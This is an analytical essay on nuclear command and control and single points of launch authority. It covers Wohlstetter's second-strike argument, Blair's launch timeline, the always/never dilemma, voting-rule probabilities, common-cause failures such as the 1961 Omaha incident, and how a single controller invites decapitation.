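# Single Points of Control over Nuclear Weapons and the Balance of Power

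## How nuclear deterrence works and how a launch order travels

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. A state that relies on it needs its opponent to believe that attacking would bring unacceptable damage in return, but does not need to be able to stop the attack or win the war that follows. The opponent must believe that enough weapons would survive to do the damage and that someone or something would order their release. A single point of control is a person, organisation or machine through which every such order, or every decision to hold back, has to pass.

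### What deters is what would survive

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's weapons, or its ability to use them, before it can fire. A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb such an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage. In the 1950s many Western politicians and writers did not distinguish between the two and assumed that owning hydrogen bombs was enough to keep the peace. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, disputed this in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He argued that a state deters an attack only if it can "strike back in spite of it".

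Wohlstetter's best example came from the journalist Richard Rovere, who imagined that the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere concluded that a Soviet attack would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that this assumes the ten bombs would reach their targets. He estimated that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand a blast anywhere outside the crater, a bomber's chance of surviving the attack directed at it would be about one in a million.

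Wohlstetter listed six hurdles, all of which a retaliatory force has to clear. It must run in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation. Suppose a force has 1,000 warheads, half of which would survive an attack, and four-fifths of the survivors would get through. If the order goes out, 400 warheads reach their targets. If it does not, none do, and buying another 1,000 warheads would not change that.

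Wohlstetter's figures covered the bombers and bases of the early 1960s, and missile submarines have since made it much easier for nuclear weapons to survive an attack. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the annual survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), note that four states adopted submarines early because a surprise attack could hardly reach them. They add that a submarine can also look like a first-strike weapon, because a modern missile fired from close to another state's coast arrives much sooner than one fired from a distant silo. But Wohlstetter had already seen that submarines, though the best hidden weapons, would be among the hardest to reach with an order, since an enemy could jam long-distance radio and destroy the communication centres.

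When two opponents both have a second-strike capability, each can destroy the other even after suffering the worst attack the other can launch. This condition is called mutual assured destruction. It is the usual basis for strategic stability, in which neither side sees an advantage in striking first during a crisis (crisis stability) and neither feels strong pressure to build more weapons in peacetime.

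Mutual deterrence has to be maintained. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on missile defences, which kept both open to retaliation. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, recounts how they then raced to put several warheads on each missile, which multiplied the targets that one side could hit in a first strike. Wohlstetter had called deterrence a matter of comparative risks. A government that expects to be attacked, or to lose a smaller war badly, may judge striking first less dangerous than waiting. Doubt about its own ability to retaliate also increases the incentive to strike first. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan 2025) argues that AI could now create such doubt. If an adversary's AI-enhanced sensors could reliably find a state's submarines and mobile launchers, that state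 would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate and have more reason to pre-empt.

### From the satellites to the crews

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that detect an attack, carry the decision and pass orders to the weapons. Shanahan, a former US Air Force general, counts more than 100 separate NC3 systems in the Air Force alone.

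The system must ensure that weapons fire when properly ordered, which is called positive control, and that they do not fire without a proper order, which is called negative control. Hays reports that insiders call this the "always/never rule". The two requirements conflict, because every lock or second signature that makes an improper launch harder also adds a way for a proper order to fail. Most US nuclear weapons carry permissive action links, electronic locks that require a code before the weapon will arm, and Hays observes that their designers slowed the process on purpose.

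In *Loose cannons*, Bruce Blair (2020) reconstructed minute by minute how a US launch order would travel during a Russian attack with land-based missiles, which would be in flight for about half an hour. Blair had worked in an underground launch centre in Montana in 1973, where his crew controlled 50 Minuteman missiles. His times are an insider's estimates, because the official procedures are secret, and he was arguing for reform. They are consistent with Hays's independent figure of 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack.

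Within a minute of the launch, infrared satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust. The data go immediately to warning teams at several sites, including NORAD (the US-Canadian command that watches for attack on North America), Strategic Command (which runs the US nuclear forces) and the Pentagon war room. By minute four, the NORAD and Strategic Command teams must report no, medium or high confidence that the threat is real. Medium or high confidence triggers a call to the president. Between minutes four and nine, officers connect whichever senior advisers they can reach to an emergency conference.

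The briefing lasts about a minute. A one-star general or a colonel describes the threat, the possible responses and how many civilians each response would kill in Russia, then makes a recommendation. A military aide shows the president cards that summarise the options. The aide's "football", a briefcase containing the war plans and secure communications equipment, goes wherever the president goes.

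The president then has until about minute seventeen to decide. Ronald Reagan complained that he would have six minutes. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may be on the line, but they mostly listen unless the president asks for their views, and the president alone has the authority to order a launch. Meanwhile, between roughly minutes ten and fifteen, ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight. US practice calls for confirmation by two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, so that a single fault cannot be mistaken for an attack. In Blair's sequence, the president has therefore heard the options and a recommendation before any radar has confirmed the satellite warning.

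Once the president has chosen, the war room asks for proof of identity, and the president answers with codes from a card called the "biscuit". This takes about half a minute. These codes only establish who is speaking. The military has always held the codes that show crews an order is valid, which Blair stresses because popular accounts get it wrong.

By minute twenty the war room has sent the order, an encrypted emergency action message about half as long as a tweet. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, and the codes to authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. It goes directly to the crews of submarines, silos and bombers over several separate paths. To reach submerged submarines, the Navy flies aircraft that trail long wire antennas and transmit at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater. Crews compare the message with sealed codes they already hold, and two people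 must act together at each critical step. Silo crews need about two minutes to authenticate the order, set the targets, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals.

The missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. Russian warheads begin to land between minutes 27 and 30, so in this reconstruction the last missile launches at about the time the first warhead lands. Submarines start firing about ten minutes later. Bombers release their weapons after eight to twelve hours.

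Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before enemy warheads land. In Wohlstetter's terms, it avoids the hurdle of surviving the attack, and the order goes out while the command system is still intact. But the decision is irrevocable and rests on sensor data alone. Ballistic missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled, so Wohlstetter expected in 1958 that governments would want much clearer evidence before firing them. A government that waits for the first detonations, or rides out the whole attack, has better evidence but fewer weapons left to fire. US plans contain elements of all three options, according to Hays, and the government deliberately keeps opponents uncertain about which it would choose.

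Defenders of launch on warning say that an attacker has less reason to strike missile silos if the missiles might be launched before the attacking warheads arrive. Blair cited a 2019 Pentagon study that saw value even in the risk of a rushed American overreaction, because that risk would make Russian planners less confident that they could control a war. He thought this was reckless because a president with six minutes to decide may act on a false report or answer a limited attack with an unlimited one. In his view, a force and command system that can survive an attack are enough to deter it.

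Much of the dispute is about whether the forces and the command system would survive an attack. Submarines weaken the case for launching quickly, since they can wait for weeks. Doubts about whether an order could reach them after an attack, which Blair himself had, restore some of that case. Launch on warning also works only against slower attacks. Missiles from submarines off the US coast would arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, before the sequence above could finish, and a low-flying cruise missile might give no warning.

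### The setting in 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 they held 12,187 warheads, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on ballistic missiles kept on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

| State | Military stockpile | Of which deployed |
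|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 34 |
| France | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 |
| India | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 |
| Israel | 90 | 0 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 |

"Deployed" here means placed on missiles or held at bases with operational forces. The small Chinese and Indian figures in that column are the least certain in the table.

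The Russian and American numbers will now be harder to check. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 and required them to exchange data, expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Russia had offered to keep the limits in force, but the US government declined, saying it wanted a better agreement that included China (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). By September the Kremlin's spokesman was complaining that talks on a successor should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

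In November the Russian, Chinese and US presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But China is resisting President Trump's push for a three-way treaty, in large part because its arsenal is smaller, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026).

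China's arsenal is growing faster than any other. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that even 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 would be only about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile. The change in how China would use its weapons may matter more. For decades it kept warheads and missiles apart in peacetime, which ruled out a quick launch. The US Defense Department now believes that China is building an "early warning counterstrike" posture, which is close to launch on warning. According to the Department's 2025 assessment, Chinese satellites can detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, about as fast as in Blair's timeline for the United States. This assessment comes from a rival, and in November 2025 the Chinese government reaffirmed its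 pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Launch on warning is compatible with that pledge because it is intended as retaliation, but a launch in response to a false warning would be a first strike.

The United States is rebuilding its own NC3, much of which dates from the Cold War. New aircraft are to replace the E-4B flying command posts, and new communications satellites are due by the 2030s. Digital equipment is replacing analogue, which makes the system faster but gives cyberattackers more openings. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI so far has mainly a supporting role in such systems, such as predicting maintenance needs, and no part in launch authority. Hays raises a more immediate problem with warning satellites. The existing ones are formally certified for nuclear use, and a report from them alone might be enough to wake the president. The larger networks of cheaper satellites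 now going into orbit may feed the same warning picture without that certification, and Hays finds no settled answer to how much weight their data should carry.

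## What counts as a single point of control

A single point of control is a point that every route to launching nuclear weapons, or every route to holding back, has to pass through. The controller is whoever or whatever occupies that point. Such points are rarer than points where someone could delay or garble an order. In Blair's timeline, a US launch order passes through many of the latter, including warning teams, the president, a war room and several crews.

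### Launching alone and blocking alone

The definition covers both the power to launch alone and the power to block a launch alone. A controller can launch alone if every way of holding the weapons back depends on that controller, because nobody else can then stop a launch. It can block a launch alone if every way of launching requires its agreement.

Which power someone has depends on what happens when everyone else with a say disagrees. A general can launch alone if the weapons fire when she says yes and all the others say no, and she can block alone if they don't fire when she says no and all the others say yes. Several people can have the same power. If any of three commanders may fire, each can launch alone, and if three keys must turn together, each key-holder can block alone. But if one person can launch alone, nobody else can block alone, because the weapons would fire despite their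 refusal. So if one person has both powers, nobody else has either.

What counts as a single point of control may differ between law and practice. In *The Finger on the Button*, a survey of launch procedures in all nine nuclear states, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) distinguish the authority to order a launch from the ability to carry it out. In most of these states, and perhaps all, the people with the authority rank far above those with the ability. A president has the right to order a launch, but the launch keys are with a missile crew that lacks that right.

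### Centralised command, automation and single points of failure

Centralised command keeps the decision with the people at the top rather than officers in the field, but it does not determine how many of those people must agree. Pakistan centralises the decision in an Employment Control Committee chaired by the prime minister. A retired Pakistani general cited by Lewis and Tertrais said that the committee would seek consensus but that a majority vote would be enough. If the members vote as they see fit, none of them can launch or block alone. Delegation can multiply single points of control, for example if ten field commanders may each fire the whole force on their own judgement.

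A system that requires two officials to agree to a launch still has a single point of control if one person holds both offices. *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein 2019), a comparison of who can start and who can veto a launch, describes a Chinese system in which the heads of two civilian committees apparently both have to agree, but Xi Jinping heads both. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, concludes that a state that creates two roles as a check should not let one person fill them.

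Whether control is automated is separate from whether it rests at a single point. A machine can have one of three votes, so that the other two can overrule its mistakes, and a person can have the only vote. A machine becomes a controller when its output leads to a launch without further agreement, or when a launch cannot happen without that output. A coded lock on a warhead meets neither condition in any meaningful sense, because whoever holds the code decides whether the lock opens.

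Warning computers are harder to classify. Blair thought that a president with a few minutes to decide, a prepared list of options and a recommendation from the briefing officer might be "the steamrolled party". Even then, the president would be the controller, because a refusal would stop the launch. But the sensors and the briefing would have shaped the president's decision and the views of any adviser on the same call.

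A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown disables a system. It is usually unintended and not used to make decisions, but it can become a single point of control if someone finds it and learns to operate it at will. If every launch order ran through one relay, a saboteur with access to that relay could block them alone. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) therefore recommends that states reduce the number and exposure of such critical nodes.

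### The always/never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver named the conflict between positive and negative control the "always/never dilemma", because the weapons must always fire on a proper order and never otherwise. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to the US Senate, Feaver (2017) said that doubt about whether the weapons would fire when ordered tempts an adversary to strike early in a crisis, and that a single use without a proper order could begin an escalation that ends in the destruction of whole societies.

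Feaver illustrated the conflict with predelegation, which gives subordinates advance authority to fire under stated conditions. It frustrates an enemy who plans to kill the leadership, but raises the risk that a confused officer will fire during battle. Tight control carries the opposite risk that a system will "fail impotent", in Feaver's phrase, and be unable to fire even when the president orders it to. This is worse than failing safe, which means that a system does not go off when something breaks.

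Some measures avoid the conflict almost entirely. US warheads contain sensors that prevent a detonation unless the weapon has gone through the spin, acceleration and change of altitude of a real flight. These sensors keep a warhead dropped from a crane from exploding without disabling one on its way to a target. Feaver also favoured anything that gives leaders more time, such as better communications with advisers, provided it did not leave the arsenal unusable in a crisis.

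*Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (Avin and Amadae, 2019) restates the dilemma as a computer security policy in which authorised people must always be able to detect an attack as well as answer it. Blinding a radar therefore breaks the "always" half of the policy, just as jamming a transmitter does.

Feaver warned that the official rules may not describe what people do. He ranked the human element above the rules, and the rules above the equipment. The more tightly top commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to invent workarounds, which their commanders may not know about or understand. An officer who on paper can block a launch alone may thus have lost that power years ago. States may also change the rules as a crisis develops. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* suggests that some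 will do so because they cannot risk "failing impotent", or being left unable to use their weapons. Arceneaux, a political scientist, argues that handing the ability to fire to lower-level commanders early in a crisis endangers stability. Analysts who identify single points of control therefore need to specify the moment they are describing.

### Three controllers and three rules

The choice of rule shifts risk between wrong launches and failures to launch, as a small calculation shows. Suppose each controller has a 0.01 probability of launching wrongly in a false alarm and a 0.05 probability of failing to launch in a real attack. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones. Suppose also that the controllers err independently, so that one controller's mistake makes another's no more likely.

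This example gives each of three controllers an independent 0.01 probability of launching wrongly and 0.05 probability of failing to retaliate. If any one of them can launch alone, the probability of a wrong launch is 1 − 0.99³, or 0.0297. Retaliation fails only if all three fail, with probability 0.05³, or 0.000125. If all three must agree, a wrong launch requires three simultaneous errors, with probability 0.01³, or 0.000001. But retaliation then fails if even one controller fails, with probability 1 − 0.95³, or 0.143.

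If two of the three controllers must agree, the system fails only when two or all three of them err. The probability of a wrong launch is then 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The same formula with 0.05 gives a probability of about 0.007 for a failure to launch.

| Rule | Wrong launch in a false alarm | No launch in a real attack | Who can launch alone | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
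| One controller | 0.01 | 0.05 | The controller | The controller |
| Any one of three | 0.0297 | 0.000125 | Each of the three | Nobody |
| All three together | 0.000001 | 0.143 | Nobody | Each of the three |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.007 | Nobody | Nobody |

Compared with a single controller, letting any one of three controllers launch cuts failures to launch by a factor of 400 but roughly triples wrong launches. Requiring all three to agree cuts wrong launches by a factor of 10,000 but nearly triples failures to launch. This trade-off is the always/never dilemma, but reducing one kind of error does not always increase the other. The two-of-three rule produces fewer of both than a single controller does. More independent judgement, or better judgement by each controller, can also reduce both.

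The two columns of probabilities also apply to different events, false alarms and real attacks, and false alarms may be far more common. If there were 100 false alarms for every real attack, a single controller would on average launch wrongly once before the attack came. Under a two-of-three rule, the average would be 0.03 wrong launches. A state that expects many alarms and few attacks should therefore give the wrong-launch column more weight than a direct comparison of the two columns would.

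The calculation doesn't account for delay or enemy attack. Three people take longer to consult than one, and an attacker may try to kill them. Killing one would be enough to prevent retaliation if all three must agree, or two if any two must agree. Wellerstein calls this the "gaming" problem. He suggests that a divided system could revert to a single decision-maker under conditions fixed beforehand, which would remove the attacker's incentive to kill them. But a broken telephone line could then also leave one person in control.

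### When the controllers fail together

Multiplying the probabilities in those sums is valid only if the errors are independent. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Suppose that on one occasion in ten the three controllers share a fault, such as a misleading display, so that either all of them err or none does, and that on the other nine they err independently. Each probability is then one-tenth of the single controller's figure plus nine-tenths of the figure in the table.

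For the two-of-three rule, the probability of a wrong launch rises roughly fourfold, from 0.0003 to about 0.0013. For the all-three rule, it rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand. The rule that any one of three may launch is strongest at ensuring retaliation, but the probability that retaliation fails also rises about fortyfold, from 0.000125 to 0.005. Adding controllers hardly helps, since a hundred of them, all required to agree and all subject to the same one-in-ten fault, would still launch wrongly about once in a thousand false alarms.

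If the controllers share every fault, all the rules give the same figures as a single controller, 0.01 and 0.05. Three copies of one AI model may come close to this. They have the same learned parameters, so if they receive the same data and answer without any randomness, they will make the same mistakes, and the system will have only one judgement even though a diagram of it would show three votes.

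An enemy who causes errors deliberately makes the problem worse. Avin and Amadae describe inputs crafted to make a trained model reliably give the wrong answer, a weakness for which they knew no robust remedy in 2019. The figure of 0.01 is for errors that occur by chance, so it does not apply to an attacker who has found such an input. Avin and Amadae also note that a two-person rule forces an attacker to corrupt two insiders. An input that fools one copy of a model, however, would also fool the other two.

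Engineers could make the copies less alike by feeding each one from a different sensor, which would help if a sensor failed, or by adding randomness to their answers, which would help against occasional slips. Neither would remove a blind spot that all three had acquired in training. Using three different models would help more, but models that learned from similar data could still share errors. The useful test is how often the second controller errs when the first one has. In the example, the second errs one time in a hundred if the controllers are independent and every time if they are identical. The same test applies to three officers who had the same training and are looking at the same screen.

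The US Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, learned about common causes on 24 November 1961. *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways* (Fryklund, 1962) gave the first public account. At about 5 a.m., the signal board at the command's headquarters in Omaha showed that something had gone wrong with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, the radars that watched for missiles coming over the Arctic. The officers knew an attacker would have good reason to destroy those radars first. They tried to call the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too.

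The system had duplicate and even triplicate circuits, so in theory no ordinary fault could cut off the radars and Colorado Springs at the same time. When contact with both was lost, General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, ordered all the bombers on alert to taxi to their runways with hydrogen bombs on board. Contact returned after slightly more than four minutes. It turned out that the back-up lines "all ran together at one point", and the fault had occurred there.

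The accounts agree that lines their users believed to be independent failed in one place, but they disagree about the cause. The Pentagon would not tell Fryklund exactly what it was. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* attributes the failure to a telephone company's switch in Colorado, and Mental Floss attributes it to an overheated motor at a relay station there. *Threatening Coincidence* adds that a bomber in the air averted a response by contacting one of the radar sites directly.

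The Colorado relay was a single point of failure but not a single point of control, because its breakdown could neither send the bombers to their targets nor hold them back. Power could not start a war by himself that morning either under the official procedures, because bombers that had taken off would have turned back without a further order, and the president would have had time to decide. The relay's failure misled the officers in Omaha, who reasonably suspected an attack because they wrongly believed their lines were independent. Suppose each of two lines fails by accident once in a thousand nights. If they are independent, both fail together once in a million nights, so an officer who finds both dead has good reason to suspect an enemy. If both run through the same faulty relay, they fail together about once in a thousand nights, and the double failure is much weaker evidence of an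 attack.

Engineers usually protect a system by giving it several back-ups of different kinds. The United States, for example, asks for confirmation from both satellites and radars. Lindsay calls this heterogeneity and contrasts it with "technical monocultures", in which one attack works everywhere. But different systems are harder to connect, redundant ones cost more, and both make more work for the people who run them.

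### Who can order a launch in the nine nuclear states

The table draws on Lewis and Tertrais and on Wellerstein, and describes the arrangements as they understood them in 2019. Governments keep most of the details secret and may have changed the arrangements since.

| State | Who has authority to order a launch | Whose agreement the order also needs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Nobody's |
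| Russia | President | Apparently the defence minister's or the chief of the General Staff's |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | Nobody's, though two officials authenticate the order |
| France | President | Possibly that of the head of the president's military staff, who enters a separate code |
| China | Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping | Unclear; the decision is probably Xi's |
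| Israel | Prime minister | The defence minister's, or another minister's if the prime minister holds both posts |
| India | Prime minister, as head of a political council | Unclear |
| Pakistan | Employment Control Committee, chaired by the prime minister | A majority of the committee |
| North Korea | Supreme leader | Nobody's, as far as outsiders know |

Lewis and Tertrais broadly distinguish presidential systems, where one elected person decides, from parliamentary ones, where ministers expect to decide together even if the law names only the prime minister. They found little evidence that potential adversaries regard the collective systems as less credible. This is mildly reassuring, although no adversary has tested such a system with a nuclear attack.

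The US president has the authority to order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, neither military leaders nor Congress can overrule the order. The defence secretary does not have to confirm it, although many people believe otherwise. By law, the chain of command runs from the president through the secretary to the commanders "unless the president directs otherwise", as Blair summarises it, and the launch procedure skips the secretary.

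The president cannot fire nuclear weapons without military officers, who have a duty to refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality would more probably lead to consultations and a changed order than to a refusal. Wellerstein asks why, if people are counting on a military veto, nobody has written it down. An informal veto leaves everyone, including the officers who would have to use it, unsure whether the president's decision alone is enough for a launch. A later section discusses whether officers would disobey.

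Presidents acquired this authority to stop launches. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) shows that the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the July 1945 directive to bomb Japan, which provided for further bombs as soon as they were ready. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that no more be dropped without his express authority. A National Security Council paper made presidential control formal policy in 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* describes sole authority as partly a protection against rogue commanders and mistakes in the field. Truman's officials worried that generals might be too ready to use the bomb, so they gave control of it to one civilian, the president. Because they did not require anyone else's agreement, the president could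 order a launch alone as well as block one.

In practice, presidents have not always been able to block a launch alone. Blair writes that every president from Eisenhower to Reagan gave senior officers advance authority to fire if an attack cut them off from Washington. Lewis and Tertrais date the main arrangement to 1957–1968 and say a narrower authority for air defence weapons lasted until 1992. According to Blair, the Clinton administration withdrew the authority in about 1993 but left the launch and unlock codes spread among military command posts. A president's refusal is therefore final in law, but the command posts still have the means to send an order that looks valid.

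Russia seems to divide the decision to launch among three people. The president, the defence minister and probably the chief of the General Staff each have a *Cheget*, a briefcase that connects them to a special communications network. Wellerstein reports that a launch apparently needs two of the three votes, and that outsiders do not know whether the president's must be one of them. If any two votes are enough, nobody is a single point of control, and the minister and the chief could launch over the president's objection. If the president and one other must agree, the president can block a launch but cannot order one alone.

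With the illustrative numbers used earlier, the version that requires the president would launch wrongly with probability 0.0002, slightly better than the ordinary two-of-three rule. It would fail to launch with probability 0.052, compared with 0.007 for the two-of-three rule. If one controller can block a launch alone, the system's risk of failing to launch is at least as high as that person's. Likewise, if one controller can launch alone, the system's risk of a wrong launch is at least as high as that person's.

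Both calculations make the Russian system look better than it is if the three votes are not independent. The president appoints the other two, and all three would probably rely on the same warning data. Lewis and Tertrais describe the briefcases as neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch, since the General Staff holds the launch codes and sends the order to the forces. Russia also has a last-resort system, Perimeter, which could pass on a launch order if the leadership were dead, but a person has to switch it on and people remain part of the process.

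Only the prime minister can authorise a launch from Britain's submarines, but it is less clear who controls the weapons if the government no longer exists. Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the commander of each of the four missile submarines, to be opened if the state has been destroyed. The options have included retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement, and placing the submarine under an ally's command. The submarines have no equivalent of the coded locks on American warheads. The captain and the executive officer together open a safe on board that holds the codes and the firing trigger.

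While London can communicate, the prime minister has the authority to order or block a launch without anyone else's agreement. Once London can't, control depends on the prime minister's letter to each submarine's captain. If the letter orders or forbids retaliation, the prime minister is still the controller, though perhaps dead, and made the decision without knowing anything about the attack. If it leaves the decision to the captain, the captain controls that submarine's missiles, subject to the crew's cooperation. Two submarines at sea with such letters would be two separate points of control, and neither captain could restrain the other. If every letter instead gave the same firm instruction, the prime minister's decision would survive an enemy's attack, but no one could correct it.

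## Why a single controller invites a first strike

An attacker who hopes to escape retaliation can try to destroy the other side's weapons, or can try to stop anyone from ordering their use. Strategists call the latter decapitation, an attack on leaders and command links. The argument that a single point of control invites decapitation has four premises:

1. Every launch order has to pass through one controller.
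2. An enemy can find that controller and disable it.
3. Without the controller nobody fires the weapons, even though they have survived.
4. Both sides know all this.

If the premises hold, a state can have a large, well-hidden arsenal and still have no second-strike capability. Suppose it has ten missile submarines at sea, and its enemy has a 0.9 probability of finding and sinking each one. The probability of sinking all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so at least one submarine survives to fire about two times in three. If the enemy has the same probability of finding and killing the state's only controller, an attack on the controller prevents retaliation nine times in ten.

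*The Three-Body Problem* (Edelman, 2026), a study of the US command system by a former under-secretary of defense, argues that a decapitating attack is probably the only imaginable way to win a nuclear war decisively. Edelman thinks such an attack may be unlikely, but that planners have to take it seriously because the consequences would be so large.

### How few warheads it might take

Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, estimated that 1 to 5 percent of the US or Soviet arsenal could incapacitate the opponent's command system, and that 1 percent was probably enough. He expected fairly large numbers of individual weapons to survive such an attack, but not the organisations that managed them. He took the range from several estimates that he did not name, so readers can't check their assumptions about accuracy, warning time or back-up command posts.

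Each superpower then had more than 20,000 warheads, so even 1 percent meant at least 200. The percentage would be different for today's smaller arsenals, because the number of sites an attacker has to hit does not depend on how many warheads it owns. Press (2019) judges in *NC3 and Crisis Instability* that even the United States probably has only a few dozen critical command sites and links, compared with hundreds of targets connected with its missiles, bombers and submarines. If there are forty such sites and links, assigning two warheads to each would take 80 warheads, about 4.5 percent of the 1,796 that Russia has deployed.

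Press points out that the attack may only have to slow the warning, the decision or the transmission of orders while other warheads are on their way to the silos and airfields, rather than silence the command system permanently. Delay should help an attacker much less against submarines at sea, since the crews can wait for weeks and the attacker has no fixed target to destroy in the meantime. To stop the submarines from firing, the attacker has to cut them off from orders permanently or kill everyone with the authority to send one.

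Analysts disagree about how exposed the US system is. Edelman notes that adversaries know where the fixed alternatives to the Pentagon war room are and would probably destroy them, leaving the US heavily dependent on a few aircraft. He also cites a Russian project to put a nuclear weapon in orbit, where it could disable warning satellites, and a 2021 Chinese test of a weapon that travels part of the way round the Earth in orbit before descending. He concedes that neither proves an intention to attack. He also acknowledges that James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment is much more optimistic, having argued in 2025 that the threat to US command systems was manageable.

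Press worries more about other countries. Since 1991, almost every major US military operation has begun with air and missile strikes on radars, communications and leaders. Several nuclear states run their conventional and nuclear forces through the same command systems, so strikes meant to win a conventional war could also cut off command of the nuclear weapons. In a state like North Korea, where one leader apparently has sole authority, a bomb aimed at that leader for conventional military reasons would also be a nuclear decapitation strike.

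### More routes and better-hidden routes

A state can make decapitation harder by adding routes for its orders or by hiding the ones it has. If it has only one route, and a first strike has a 90 percent chance of destroying that route, retaliation has a 90 percent chance of failing. Adding two independent routes that are just as exposed reduces the chance of failure only to 0.9³, or 73 percent. Hiding the original route well enough that the strike has a 30 percent chance of destroying it reduces the chance of failure to 30 percent. With three independent routes hidden that well, the chance falls to 0.3³, or 2.7 percent.

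The routes must be separate from beginning to end. If three radio networks all carry orders from the same president, the decision still depends on one person, unless a successor can take over quickly. The networks may also share a relay nobody has noticed, as the lines to Omaha did in 1961. Hayes (2026) argues in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* that the methods US Strategic Command uses to estimate the reliability of its command procedures may give commanders false confidence about how those procedures would work under nuclear attack.

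### The fear of being struck first

A weak command system is dangerous even if neither side wants a war. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) argued that wars result from decisions rather than accidents, and that a frightened government may decide to attack as insurance against a worse war started by the enemy. Each side also knows that the other may be thinking this way, which gives it a further reason to fear an attack.

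A simple rule describes the choice, although Schelling's article contains no such numbers. Suppose a state's losses in a war are F if it strikes first and S if the enemy does, and the state estimates the probability of an enemy attack as p. If peace brings no losses, the expected loss is pS from waiting and F from striking. The state does better by striking when pS > F, or p > F/S.

If F is 95 and S is 100, a government that follows this rule strikes only when it is more than 95 percent sure that an attack is coming. If F is 30, the threshold falls to 30 percent. A few ambiguous radar reports during a bad week of diplomacy could push the government's estimate above 30 percent, but they should hardly ever push it above 95.

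F depends largely on the other side's ability to order retaliation. Suppose that retaliation would cost the attacker 100, the same as being struck first, and that an attack which prevents retaliation costs it nothing. The command systems in the previous example then give these thresholds:

| Victim's command system | Probability that retaliation fails | F | Attacker strikes if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
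| One exposed route | 0.9 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Three exposed routes | 0.73 | 27 | 0.27 |
| One hidden route | 0.3 | 70 | 0.70 |
| Three hidden routes | 0.027 | 97 | 0.97 |

The assumption that a successful attack does the attacker no harm is too generous, because the attacker would have to live with the fallout and with every other state's reaction. Leaders may also refuse to gamble on averages when they could lose their own cities. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post about how an AI-equipped state might disarm a rival, similarly argues that a large technological lead could make decapitation possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk of an unprovoked attack. The rule gives the same result in peacetime, when p is close to zero and even an F of 10 is too high to justify attacking. The danger comes in a crisis, when waiting also looks risky.

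Fear of an attack can then lead to one, even if neither government wants war. Suppose two governments each have a threshold of 30 percent, and each thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other wants war. Both wait. But if each also thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the other will attack out of fear if it does not want war, its estimate of p rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.325, which is above the threshold. With thresholds of 95 percent, the same suspicions would leave both waiting. Each would have to put the chance of an attack out of fear above about 94 percent before it struck.

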